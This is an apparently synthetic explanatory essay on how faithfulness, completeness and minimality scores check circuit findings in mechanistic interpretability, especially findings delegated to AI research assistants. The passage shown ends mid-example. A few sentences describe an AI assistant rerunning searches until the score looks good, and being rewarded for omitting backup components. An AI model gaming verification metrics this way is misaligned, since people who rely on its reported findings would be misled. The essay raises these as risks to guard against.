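# Faithfulness metrics as checks on circuit findings produced by AI research assistants

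## What an AI assistant delivers when it reports a circuit

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts compute. Its typical product is a circuit, a small set of the network's components and the connections between them that a researcher claims is responsible for one behaviour. For years people found circuits by hand, but since 2025 they have given more and more of this work to AI assistants. "AI assistants" here means both language-model agents, which write and run their own experiments, and search policies trained specifically to find circuits.

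Someone then has to decide whether to believe the result, usually on the basis of three scores. Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output. Completeness measures whether the circuit contains everything the model uses for the behaviour, and minimality whether it contains anything unnecessary. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced all three in *Interpretability in the Wild* to check a circuit they had already analysed by hand, so they understood the mechanism before they scored it. An assistant may report a circuit that nobody understands in this way, which leaves open whether the scores alone are enough to judge it.

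### The model as a graph

The standard test model in this field is GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model from 2019. One prompt in *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which the model continues with "John". The model picks whichever of the two names the sentence has not repeated, a behaviour researchers call indirect object identification (IOI).

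Each layer of GPT-2 small has twelve attention heads, which move information from one word of the prompt to another, and one MLP layer, which transforms the information at each word separately. The whole model has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. Every component adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, which every later component reads. One can therefore draw the model as a computation graph, with an edge from each component to every later one.

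A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the full graph's size as 32,491 edges. Of these, 31,320 go into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the output. Each head reads its inputs through three channels (query, key and value), which determine where it looks and what it copies. A head in the third layer therefore has 81 incoming edges, three from the prompt and three from each of the 26 components in the first two layers.

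The researcher chooses how finely to divide the model into a graph. Wang and colleagues treated each head at each word position as its own node and left the MLP layers out of their interventions, while others split the model into individual neurons. Two reported circuits for the same behaviour may therefore not be subgraphs of the same graph, so "the IOI circuit" can mean different things depending on the graph used.

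### Switching parts off

Researchers use activation patching to test whether an edge matters. The method needs two prompts. The clean prompt is the one above, and the corrupted prompt is similar but lacks the cue. For instance, Sally might give the drink instead of Mary, so that no name repeats and the prompt provides little basis for preferring "John" to "Mary". The experimenter runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores every component's output, then runs it on the clean prompt, replacing the value at a single edge with the stored corrupted one. If the model's preference for "John" shrinks, that edge carried information the behaviour depends on.

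A common measure of the preference is the logit difference, which is the raw score the model gives "John" minus the raw score it gives "Mary". Over 100,000 prompts of this kind, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

The same trick tests a whole circuit. The experimenter overwrites every edge *outside* the circuit at once and looks at whether "John" still wins.

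The choice of corrupted prompt largely determines what the experiment tests, so a circuit reported without its corrupted prompts is incompletely specified. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that replacing a name with a random one changes the model's task from producing the indirect object to preferring it over a random name.

Removing a component's contribution in this way is called ablation, and there are three common kinds. Resampling ablation inserts the value from another prompt, as in the Sally example. Mean ablation inserts an average over many prompts. Zero ablation sets the contribution to zero, and it is the least trusted of the three because later components may depend on the usual average being there. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy and used means instead. They averaged over sentences built from the same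 template but with three unrelated names, which preserved the grammar while removing the information about who was who. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer resampling, arguing that averages can also push the model into states it would never reach by itself. Hanna and colleagues also resample, though they believe mean ablation would give similar results.

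### Who does which step

Conmy and colleagues describe circuit research as a series of steps. A researcher picks a behaviour, prompts that elicit it, and a metric for how strongly the model shows it. The researcher then defines the model's computational graph and uses patching to remove the parts that the behaviour doesn't need, until a sparse subgraph remains. These steps are localisation, which identifies the components and edges that form the circuit. Explaining what each of them does comes afterwards.

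Wang and colleagues did both by hand, and their account of IOI is an example of a finished explanation. On the running prompt, Duplicate Token Heads detect at the second "Mary" that the name has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads move this information to the end of the sentence, where they reduce the Name Mover Heads' attention to "Mary". The Name Mover Heads then copy the remaining name. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, some of which work against the right answer.

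Algorithms took over the pruning first. Four approaches matter for what follows.

- ACDC, from Conmy and colleagues, starts at the output and works backwards, removing one edge at a time. An edge stays out if its removal moves the model's output distribution by less than a set threshold. On a task in which GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had found every one of them.
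- Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) presented in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, skips the individual tests. It multiplies the difference between an edge's clean and corrupted values by the slope of the metric, estimates all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass, and keeps the top few. The estimates are rough (on one task they correlated only weakly with true patching effects, R² = 0.27), yet EAP recovered known circuits better than ACDC on average.
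- EAP-IG, from Hanna and colleagues, repairs a blind spot. Where the metric happens to be flat at the clean prompt, EAP scores an edge near zero even if corrupting it would do great damage. EAP-IG averages the slope over several points, five in practice, on the way from the corrupted input to the clean one.
- Mask optimisation gives every edge a dial between "corrupted" and "clean" and lets gradient descent turn all the dials together, keeping the output close to the model's while closing as many as possible. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, ran it on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, and got circuits with about 0.04% of them.

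Whether such a search works can depend on the kind of ablation. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did badly when it replaced activations with corrupted values but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. Zero ablation had given Wang and colleagues noisy results on GPT-2 small.

Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods (the EAP family) and mask optimisation were the best at localisation. Later, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reported gains from combining methods and from filtering out components with unstable contributions, and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) described node masks that yield much smaller circuits than attribution does.

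Language-model agents began with the open-ended work at the other end of the routine. By November 2025, general coding agents such as Claude Code would search for a circuit on a plain instruction, according to Tan's talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). *You and Your Research Agent*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes several months of work with such agents. Some research systems handle only one stage. Khadka's trained policy prunes edges but does not interpret the circuit. The agents in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) receive a finished circuit and explain its components. *S^3martCirc* (2026) alternates between the two stages, on the view that each depends on the other,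 and *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) combines them for features, which are smaller units than circuits.

Other agents carry out whole studies. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, gave agents a hypothesis from a published paper in some tasks and only a broad goal in others, such as finding circuits related to sarcasm. When given only a broad goal, the agent also forms its own hypotheses, so it carries out every step of the routine. The agents return a plan, code and data, a walkthrough of the code, and a written report.

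### Six claims in one report

Suppose the report for the running prompt names 26 heads and adds that some detect the repeated "Mary", some suppress it and the rest copy "John". This contains at least six claims, though it reads like one finding, and evidence for one claim may have no bearing on the others.

1. *These parts suffice.* With everything else ablated, the model still prefers "John" about as strongly as before.
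2. *These parts are necessary.* This has two readings. Removing any one head may weaken the circuit, or removing the whole circuit may destroy the behaviour in the full model. The first is about surplus parts; the second is about whether the model depends on the circuit at all.
3. *Nothing else contributes.* The rest of the model plays no role in the behaviour, not even as a reserve.
4. *This is the only such mechanism.* No rival circuit, and no rival reading of the same circuit, accounts for the behaviour equally well.
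5. *Each part does the job described.* The heads labelled as copying names do copy names.
6. *The account holds on other inputs.* It covers sentences that the experimenter did not use.

The IOI circuit shows that one of these claims can be true while another is false. Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to fail when they knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which they named Backup Name Movers, took over the copying. A smaller circuit without these backups was about as faithful as the full one, so it would have passed on the first claim despite being wrong on the third.

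The sixth claim also has a problem. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions the indirect object a second time (in the running example, a remark that John had a good day). The model then assigned a higher probability to the wrong name in 23% of cases, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary prompts. The S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the extra mention, which the original analysis had not covered. Wang and colleagues had used their account of the circuit to design the sentence, and the failure fits that account, but they did not claim to fully understand what the heads were doing there.

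Faithfulness bears on the first claim, minimality on the first reading of the second, and completeness on the third. The last three claims have no score of their own, so anyone who accepts them because of the scores is making an inference.

### What a check has to achieve

A verification signal is a measurement that people use to accept or reject a finding without redoing the work. Two error rates describe how good it is. The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong findings that pass, and the false-rejection rate is the share of correct findings that fail. A stricter pass mark lowers the first and raises the second. To estimate either rate, researchers need cases where they know the right answer, such as planted circuits, which they build into a model themselves.

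Both rates depend on the claim being checked. A score could be excellent evidence that the listed parts suffice but worthless as evidence that each part does the job described. A single pass mark for the whole report would hide this difference.

Many of the circuits that pass a faithfulness check can be wrong, even if the check is usually right. If an assistant submits 1,000 circuits, of which 200 are right, and the check errs 10% of the time in each direction, it passes 180 right circuits and 80 wrong ones, so nearly a third of the circuits it accepts are wrong. With a less reliable assistant, the check needs a lower false-acceptance rate to keep that share from rising.

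Khan and colleagues had two language models grade each explanation and kept the lower grade, because crediting a wrong claim about a mechanism does more harm than under-crediting an incomplete one. That seems right for delegated work in general. People can run the assistant again after wrongly rejecting a circuit, but a circuit they wrongly accept may become the reference for judging the next assistant.

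The main obstacle to having people check every finding is time. In the study by Bai and colleagues, human experts needed 2.2 hours on average to evaluate one research output, including rerunning the code, or about 66 hours for all 30 outputs. Haklay and colleagues' agent made 6,382 tool calls while explaining the components of six known circuits, and nobody is going to read thousands of tool calls for every batch of findings. Tan also argues that the field is now held back by reviewing and trusting experiments rather than by running them. A faithfulness score takes little more than some runs of the model; Khadka uses twenty pairs of prompts per behaviour. If such a score had tolerable error rates, it would remove most of the backlog.

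### The argument for trusting the scores

Spelled out, the case for accepting a circuit on its scores needs four premises.

1. A higher score marks a better circuit.
2. Passing all three scores singles out the mechanism.
3. The scores keep their meaning when an assistant optimises them.
4. A verified subgraph verifies the explanation that comes with it.

If all four hold, a person can accept the assistant's report without working through it. Each can fail separately, causing a different kind of damage.

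An assistant that proposes many candidate circuits usually keeps the one with the best score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) introduces the term misranking for a pair in which the circuit that better reproduces the model's answers on unseen prompts gets the lower faithfulness score. This can happen because many faithfulness scores compare whole output distributions. When "John" and "Mary" are nearly tied, a tiny shift in the distribution flips the answer, while a much larger shift elsewhere may not change any answer. Experiments are needed to measure how often misranking happens and how much less of the model's behaviour the chosen circuit reproduces as a result.

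The second premise is that good scores are enough to show that the circuit is *the* mechanism, so it covers the third and fourth claims on the list. It also sets a high standard for assistants, since the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand did not pass their own hardest completeness tests.

The optimisation described in the third premise starts before any language-model agent is involved. ACDC keeps or drops each edge according to its effect on the gap between the circuit's output and the model's, and Bhaskar and colleagues train their masks on the same gap. A faithfulness score computed afterwards from that gap measures the quantity that the search has just minimised. Bhaskar and colleagues noticed that earlier work had evaluated circuits on the examples used to find them, and they set aside separate test prompts. Testing on new prompts detects overfitting to particular sentences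 but not to the score. An agent adds further optimisation if it can rerun the search with other thresholds, prompts or kinds of ablation until the score looks good. This creates a risk of the Goodhart effect, in which a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people or machines optimise it.

At first glance, the fourth premise looks the weakest, because the scores are calculated from a list of edges without using the explanation. If two reports listed the same 26 heads but one swapped the roles of the copying heads and the suppressing heads, both would get the same scores for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. The right explanation can also be hard to find even when the subgraph is correct. Khan and colleagues gave agents circuits that were correct by construction, and the best of the four language models they tried still assigned the wrong role to about a fifth of the components.

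## How faithfulness, completeness and minimality are measured

All three scores start from a quantity that Wang and colleagues call F, which is a circuit's average logit difference on IOI prompts with everything outside the circuit ablated. F is 3.56 for the full model M, and a good circuit C should have an F close to that.

Faithfulness is the gap between the full model's score and the circuit's, |F(M) − F(C)|, so zero is perfect. The 26-head IOI circuit had a gap of 0.46, which is 13% of the full model's score of 3.56. People usually report this as the circuit recovering 87% of the model's performance.

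Because the formula compares two averages, errors on individual prompts can cancel. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3.56 on every prompt, while the circuit's is 5.56 on half of them and 1.56 on the rest. The two averages are equal, although the circuit is off by 2 on every prompt. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) avoids this by measuring the distance between circuit and model on each prompt and then averaging those distances.

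### A model with two routes to the answer

A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that runs two identical sub-circuits in parallel and needs only one of them. In the simplest version, the model has two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if at least one of them works and 0 otherwise. The circuit {A} outputs 1, as the model does, so it is perfectly faithful even though it omits B.

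The completeness test removes the same parts from the circuit and from the model and compares the two again. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where C∖K means the circuit without the parts in K. For example, if the circuit is {A} and K is also {A}, removing K leaves the circuit empty, so it outputs 0, while the model still has B and outputs 1. The incompleteness score is then 1, the worst possible value in this example.

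Minimality means that the circuit C has no surplus parts. For each part v, there must be *some* subset K of the other parts such that removing v and K together gives a very different result from removing K alone, so that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

| Parts removed | Output of circuit {A} | Output of circuit {A, B} | Output of full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
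| B | (not in circuit) | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | (not in circuit) | 0 | 0 |

The circuit {A, B} matches the model in every row, so it is faithful and complete. It is also minimal, because removing A once B is gone changes the output from 1 to 0, and so does removing B once A is gone. Removing one part at a time from the intact circuit would make both look useless, but deleting both would lose the behaviour. If the circuit also contained an idle part D, it would still be faithful and complete but not minimal, because removing D would have no effect for any choice of K.

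A failure like the naive test's happens in real models. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) selected small sets of features (learned units that often correspond to recognisable concepts) and measured the error as how far the output moved from the original model's. When they chose features by testing them one at a time on the IOI task in Llama-3.2-1B, going from 50 features to 200 reduced the error only from 1.26 to 1.22. When they used a gradient-based method, the same increase reduced it from 1.33 to 0.85. They attribute the plateau with one-at-a-time testing to the features' robustness to single removals.

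They also measure how much two parts depend on each other, by subtracting what each restores alone from what both restore together. This gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the two-route model and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for a model that requires both A and B. Their selection method uses only the positive values, so it promotes parts that depend on each other but gives redundant parts no special treatment.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats such arrangements as logic gates and combines two kinds of intervention to find them. Noising corrupts parts during a clean run, and denoising restores clean parts during a corrupted run. In the two-route model (an OR gate), corrupting A alone changes nothing, but restoring A alone brings the answer back. In a model that needs both parts (an AND gate), corrupting A alone removes the answer, but restoring A alone doesn't bring it back. A search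 that tests single parts with only one of the two interventions will miss one kind of gate.

Niels and Iván worked out oddities in the formulas themselves on toy models in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*. If K is empty, the incompleteness score is just the faithfulness gap, so an unfaithful circuit also fails on completeness, and the second failure adds no information.

The oddest case is a model in which A produces the answer while two other parts always output +1 and −1, which cancel. The circuit made of A and the +1 part is incomplete, and deleting the +1 part makes it complete. The circuit with all three parts passes minimality because removing either constant alone changes the answer, even though both could be removed together. The same circuit fails minimality if the two constants are treated as a single node. The example depends on zero ablation, since mean or resampling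 ablation would leave a constant in place. But the general worry remains, because minimality is assessed for single parts and the researcher chooses what counts as one.

### How the IOI circuit did

Wang and colleagues could not try every subset, so they looked for ones with large incompleteness scores in three ways. They drew ten subsets at random, removed whole classes of heads (all the Name Movers, for example), and ran a greedy search. Each step of the search drew ten of the remaining heads at random and added one to K. They ran the search ten times and kept the five sets with the largest scores.

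The random subsets and the classes gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. However, the greedy search found sets of heads with scores of up to 3.09. Removing the highest-scoring set from both the circuit and the model left them differing by 87% of the model's original preference for the right name, which was 3.56. (The faithfulness figure is also 87%, by coincidence.) The sets mix heads from different classes, and one contains two Name Mover Heads, two Induction Heads and a Previous Token Head. The researchers could not explain these sets.

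The search may have missed the worst cases. The main text describes it as maximising incompleteness, but the algorithm in the appendix picks the head whose removal changes the circuit's score most, without using the full model's score. A search that maximised the gap between the two scores might find worse sets.

The smaller circuit leaves out the backup heads, the heads that work against the right answer, and a few others. It has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, and a smaller faithfulness gap (0.1 versus 0.46). Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete. But both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search, so the hardest test did not show which circuit was better.

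To test minimality, "Interpretability in the Wild" chose a set K of other heads to remove for each head, usually the rest of its class. With all four S-Inhibition Heads removed, the circuit's F is 0.24, and putting one of them back raises it to as much as 1.01. The weakest heads are two of the backups, whose removal lowers F from 0.45 to 0.41. The paper accepted this drop as enough, though it is only about 1% of the full model's F of 3.56.

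The formula ignores the direction of the change. With the other two Name Mover Heads already removed, removing the third raised F from 1.91 to 2.11. The head passes because removing it changes F. But removing a head that is said to copy the right name should lower F, and a researcher who looked only at the minimality score would not notice that F rose.

Completeness must hold for every subset K, so one bad subset refutes it, but sampling cannot confirm it. Minimality requires only one suitable K for each part of the circuit. A search that tries too few subsets can therefore make a circuit look more complete and less minimal than it is. If an assistant reports that it found no bad subset, the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly it searched, so the report should describe the search.

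### Sixty-seven million subsets

A circuit with 26 heads has 2²⁶ (67,108,864) subsets, and testing each one requires running both the circuit and the model on a set of prompts. At ten subsets a second, the full test would take about 78 days. That might be practical once for a famous circuit, but not for every candidate an assistant proposes.

Circuits made of edges have far more subsets. The smallest one that Khadka reports for a behaviour outside the training set has 290 edges, which gives about 2 × 10^87 subsets.

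Random sampling is a poor substitute for greedy search. If every subset is equally likely, a draw removes 13 of the 26 heads on average. The sets that Wang and colleagues list from their greedy search have four to seven heads, and only 1.4% of all subsets are in that range. Ten random draws have about a one in seven chance of including even one subset of that size, and that subset would also need to contain the right heads. So it isn't surprising that the random test found nothing.

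Many authors replace the subset test with something cheaper. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* uses statistical tests that need no search over circuits. Others simply split the model into the circuit and the rest. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list four tests of this sort:

- On a clean run, ablating the circuit should destroy the behaviour.
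- On a clean run, ablating everything else should leave the behaviour intact. This is ordinary faithfulness.
- On a corrupted run, restoring the circuit should bring the behaviour back.
- On a corrupted run, restoring everything else should not.

In the two-route model, the circuit {A} passes the second and third tests but fails the other two, because B alone can produce the answer. Khadka calls the first test "necessity", and when he ran it, almost nothing remained of any of the seven held-out behaviours. He also runs a specificity test, which replaces the circuit with a random subgraph of the same size. Those subgraphs scored zero, so keeping that many edges was not enough by itself.

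### The scores in current use

Khadka's faithfulness score uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the circuit's probabilities for every possible next word are from the model's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The score is f = 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence with every edge cut, so an empty circuit scores 0 and one that matches the model exactly scores 1. For example, if KL_cut is 2.0 and the circuit's divergence is 0.1, then f = 0.95.

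The f a circuit needs to pass depends on the behaviour. Khadka's policy can only choose among 3,000 preselected edges, and he sets its target slightly below the f that all 3,000 achieve together. That f is 0.93 to 0.99 for the IOI variants and 0.85 to 0.92 for completing a piece of code documentation.

The main alternative is a normalised version of the logit difference. Hanna and colleagues take the circuit's performance m, the model's performance b on clean prompts and its performance b′ on corrupted ones, and compute (m − b′)/(b − b′). They aim for at least 85% with 1–2% of the edges, or about 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 small. Miller and colleagues divide the circuit's logit difference by the model's without subtracting a baseline, so the two scores can differ when the baseline isn't zero. The IOI circuit has a logit difference of 3.10 and the full model has 3.56, which gives 87% by simple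 division. If the fully corrupted model still had a logit difference of 1, Hanna and colleagues' formula would give 82%. Miller and colleagues also found that scores are very sensitive to the choice of ablation.

KL and the logit difference can disagree because the logit difference involves only two words. A circuit could match the model's logit difference between "John" and "Mary" exactly, but give "the" a far higher probability than either name. It would score perfectly on the logit difference and badly on KL. Chen and colleagues report both scores for the IOI task. With 50 features in Llama-3.2-1B, two of their selection methods had almost the same KL (1.32 and 1.33), but recovered 15% and 27% of the logit difference. With 200 features in Gemma-2-2B, their best average recovery was 55%, with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points. An average with that much variation is weak grounds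 for accepting a circuit, and it is well below the 85% that Hanna and colleagues aimed for with attention heads and MLP layers.

A normalised score can also exceed 1. Without its two Negative Name Mover Heads, which push against the right answer, the IOI circuit's F rises to 4.07, or 114% of the full model's. Whether that is better or worse depends on whether the circuit is meant to do the task well or to match the model. Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers had used "faithfulness" for both goals, so MIB scores them separately. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that do the task well, so the 114% counts as a gain. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) penalises any departure from the model in either direction, so the 114% counts as an error of 0.14. CMD seems the right choice for checking a claimed mechanism, since a circuit that leaves out the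 parts working against the answer is missing some of the mechanism.

CPR and CMD rate a *method* rather than a single circuit. The method produces circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and faithfulness is plotted against size. CPR is the area under the curve. CMD is the area between the curve and the line where faithfulness equals 1, so 0 is best. On IOI in GPT-2 small, randomly chosen edges had a CMD of 0.75 and EAP-IG had 0.03. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) still reports CMD for new attribution methods. *Query Circuits* (2025) adapts the same distance to single circuits by clipping and flipping it so that higher is better.

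The areas barely reflect the quality of the circuits people want to read. The horizontal axis is the share of edges, so circuits with up to 2% of the edges take up only 2% of it. As long as faithfulness stays between 0 and 1, circuits in that range can add at most about 0.02 to CMD, even if they recover nothing. Hanna and colleagues look for their circuits in this range. A method with an excellent CMD may therefore still return a poor circuit at the size someone will inspect.

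The meaning of minimality has changed even more than that of faithfulness. Khadka uses the word for the number of edges a circuit keeps. Mueller and colleagues include size in the curve and acknowledge that this is mainly useful for comparing circuits with each other. Some preference for smaller circuits is needed because the whole network is trivially faithful and complete, as Miller and colleagues note. But counting parts can give a different result from Wang and colleagues' test. In the two-route model, {A, B} passes their test, while a count at equal faithfulness ranks {A}, the incomplete circuit, higher. An assistant rewarded for small, faithful circuits therefore has an incentive to leave out the backups.

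### Scores for feature-level graphs

Feature-level work needs different scores. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLP outputs from a small number of active features. In an 18-layer model, a transcoder with 10 million features led to the same next word as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The method therefore adds error nodes for each prompt, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. The result matches the original's output exactly by construction, so a faithfulness score based on output matching would be uninformative.

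Attribution-graph metrics measure how much of the computation runs through features and how much comes from error nodes. Each graph covers one prompt, and each edge is weighted by the share it contributes to its target's input. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence on the output is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the output.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from a feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets half of its own input from the prompt and half from another error node. The replacement score is the share of influence that traces back to the prompt, here 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The completeness score averages, across nodes, the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes. If each node is weighted by its influence (1 for the output and 0.8 for the feature), the score is (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5)/1.8,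 or about 0.67.

For one example prompt, the graph from a transcoder with 10 million features scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. An older design, with a separate transcoder for each layer, scored 0.37 and 0.78 on the same prompt. The new design has a much higher replacement score, which measures the share of influence traceable to the prompt, but almost the same completeness score. Heavier pruning lowers completeness. The score of a graph for another prompt fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

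These scores also take the model's attention as given. The graphs show what information moves between words, but not why the model attended where it did. In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads work by changing where the Name Mover Heads attend, so a graph of this kind could have a high completeness score without showing that step. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes some graphs essentially useless. To check that the mechanism is right, they perturb features and compare the effects in the replacement and original models, rather than treating the scores as proof. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew over further layers.

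### Three tests called completeness

"Completeness" now refers to at least three tests: Wang and colleagues' subset test, the check that the behaviour fails when the circuit is removed (Khadka's "necessity"), and the share of influence that does not come from error nodes. The same circuit can pass one of these tests and fail another.

For example, suppose the two-route model also has a part S that both A and B depend on, and that B is inactive as long as A works. The IOI circuit is somewhat similar, with S-Inhibition Heads feeding Name Movers that have backups. Now suppose an assistant reports the circuit {S, A}.

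| Test | What one does | Result for {S, A} |
|---|---|---|
| Subset test | Remove A from both: the circuit outputs 0, the model 1 | Incomplete |
| Failure of the rest | Remove S and A from the model: it outputs 0 | Passes |
| Share of influence | Trace the output on an ordinary prompt: B is silent and there are no error nodes | Passes with a perfect score |

The second test is the comparison in the subset test where K is the whole circuit. It detects that {A} is incomplete in the original two-route model, but here removing S also disables B, so the test does not detect that the backup is missing. The third test cannot reveal B because B is silent and has no influence to trace.

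Niels and Iván point out that it is debatable whether backups belong in a circuit at all. Leaving B out seems fine if the goal is to explain how the model produced this answer, since B did nothing. But B is essential to anyone who wants to switch the behaviour off or predict the effect of an intervention. A report that claims completeness should name the test it used, because passing the second or third is no evidence about backups.

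### Which claims the scores reach

Set against the six claims in an assistant's report, with the two readings of "necessary" on separate rows, the current scores cover this much:

| Claim | Scores that bear on it |
|---|---|
| These parts suffice | Faithfulness, in the KL or logit-difference form |
| No part is surplus | Wang and colleagues' minimality; a count of edges only compares circuits |
| The model depends on the circuit | Ablating the circuit in the full model |
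| Nothing else contributes, even in reserve | The subset test, as far as the search went |
| This is the only such mechanism | None |
| Each part does the job described | None |
| The account holds on other inputs | None, unless someone recomputes the scores on those inputs |

Several different circuits may pass all three scores, so passing doesn't establish that a mechanism is the only one.

The last row is the easiest to address. MIB keeps a private test set for IOI with names and objects that don't appear in its public training and test data, which checks whether a circuit works for new words. A harder version would use the sentences that mention the indirect object twice, where GPT-2 small often prefers the wrong name. A faithful circuit should prefer the wrong name about as often, and on the same sentences.

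## Whether a higher faithfulness score marks the better circuit

Hanna and colleagues concluded that people comparing circuits should measure faithfulness rather than count shared edges. An assistant that submits its highest-scoring candidate follows this advice, but the advice works only if the scores rank circuits correctly. Researchers first doubted this when they found that a single circuit's score depends heavily on how they run the test.

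### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues identify six choices in a faithfulness experiment: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole components or single edges, what to insert in their place, at which word positions, whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it, and whether to do so inside or outside the circuit. They compared seven earlier works and found that no two had made the same six choices.

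Miller and colleagues then varied some of these choices on published circuits. Wang and colleagues had described the IOI circuit as heads joined by particular edges, but tested it by ablating the heads outside it. The heads inside could still exchange signals over connections that the circuit doesn't include, such as those from the Previous Token Heads to the Name Mover Heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated every edge outside the circuit, it recovered close to 150% of the model's logit difference rather than 87%. The edge version matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described more closely, even though its behaviour is further from the full model's.

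Smaller changes also moved the IOI score:

- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- Ablating at every word position gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions the circuit specifies.
- Sentences that mention the right name second scored higher than sentences that mention it first, like the running example.
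- Mean ablation gave higher scores when the average came from more prompts. Miller and colleagues suspect that an average over a handful of prompts still pushes the model towards particular wrong names.

The score also depends on whether the percentage is calculated before or after averaging. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the percentage. Taking the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher figure, and some single prompts exceed 10,000%. A percentage can get that large when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. If the full model's logit difference is 0.02 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit scores 10,000%.

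Two other circuits were just as sensitive. The Docstring circuit belongs to a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions by naming the next argument. In the original test, with heads resampled, the circuit gave the right answer on 58% of prompts and the full model on 56%. The figure dropped sharply when Miller and colleagues ablated at the word positions that the circuit specifies. The third circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. It had passed a test with mean ablation, but its accuracy fell to zero with resampling. The inserted values came from prompts about athletes in a different sport, so they pushed the model towards a specific wrong answer. (The researchers who found this circuit wanted to locate where recall happens, and this result doesn't contradict their claim.)

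The kind of ablation can change which circuit is correct. ACDC had seemed to fail on some compiled transformers, including one that computes, at each position in a string, the share of characters so far that are "x". One of this transformer's edges carries only the position. Position values are the same in every string, so resampling from another string changes nothing and the edge looks unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the value and breaks the program. Conmy and colleagues had included the edge in their reference circuit, which is correct for zero ablation but not for the resampling their search used. Once Miller and colleagues matched the reference circuit to the ablation and made all the searches work on edges, the three algorithms they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

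They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Under zero ablation, the circuit must do the whole task, including working out that the next word should be a name. With mean ablation over similar sentences, it only has to pick the right name.

None of this shows that faithfulness scores rank circuits incorrectly. If switching from heads to edges raised every circuit's score by the same amount, an assistant would still submit the same candidate. Testing the ranking requires at least two circuits and a way to tell which is better without using the score.

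### Two circuits of the same size

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* compares circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit might do better simply by keeping more of the model. Of its fourteen tasks, four use pretrained models with published reference circuits: IOI (963 edges), Greater-Than (235 edges), Docstring (24 edges) and Acronym (8 heads). The model must produce a later year in Greater-Than and an acronym's letters in Acronym. The other ten tasks come from InterpBench, a set of small models with planted circuits.

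Each circuit gets two scores. The validation score F is minus the KL divergence between the circuit's output distribution and the model's, averaged over 100 prompts, so 0 is perfect. (Wang and colleagues' F was a logit difference.) The researchers compute F under resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation. The second score, Q, is the share of the circuit's answers that match the full model's, even where the model is wrong. They measure Q on another 100 prompts, always with resampling, using three donor prompts for each. For Greater-Than, Q is instead the share of completions with a later year, whatever year the model would choose.

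In these terms, F misranks a better circuit B and a worse circuit W if

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

Suppose that only "John" and "Mary" are possible, and that the model and two circuits assign "John" these probabilities:

| | Full model | Circuit B | Circuit W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Average KL divergence | | 0.100 | 0.002 |
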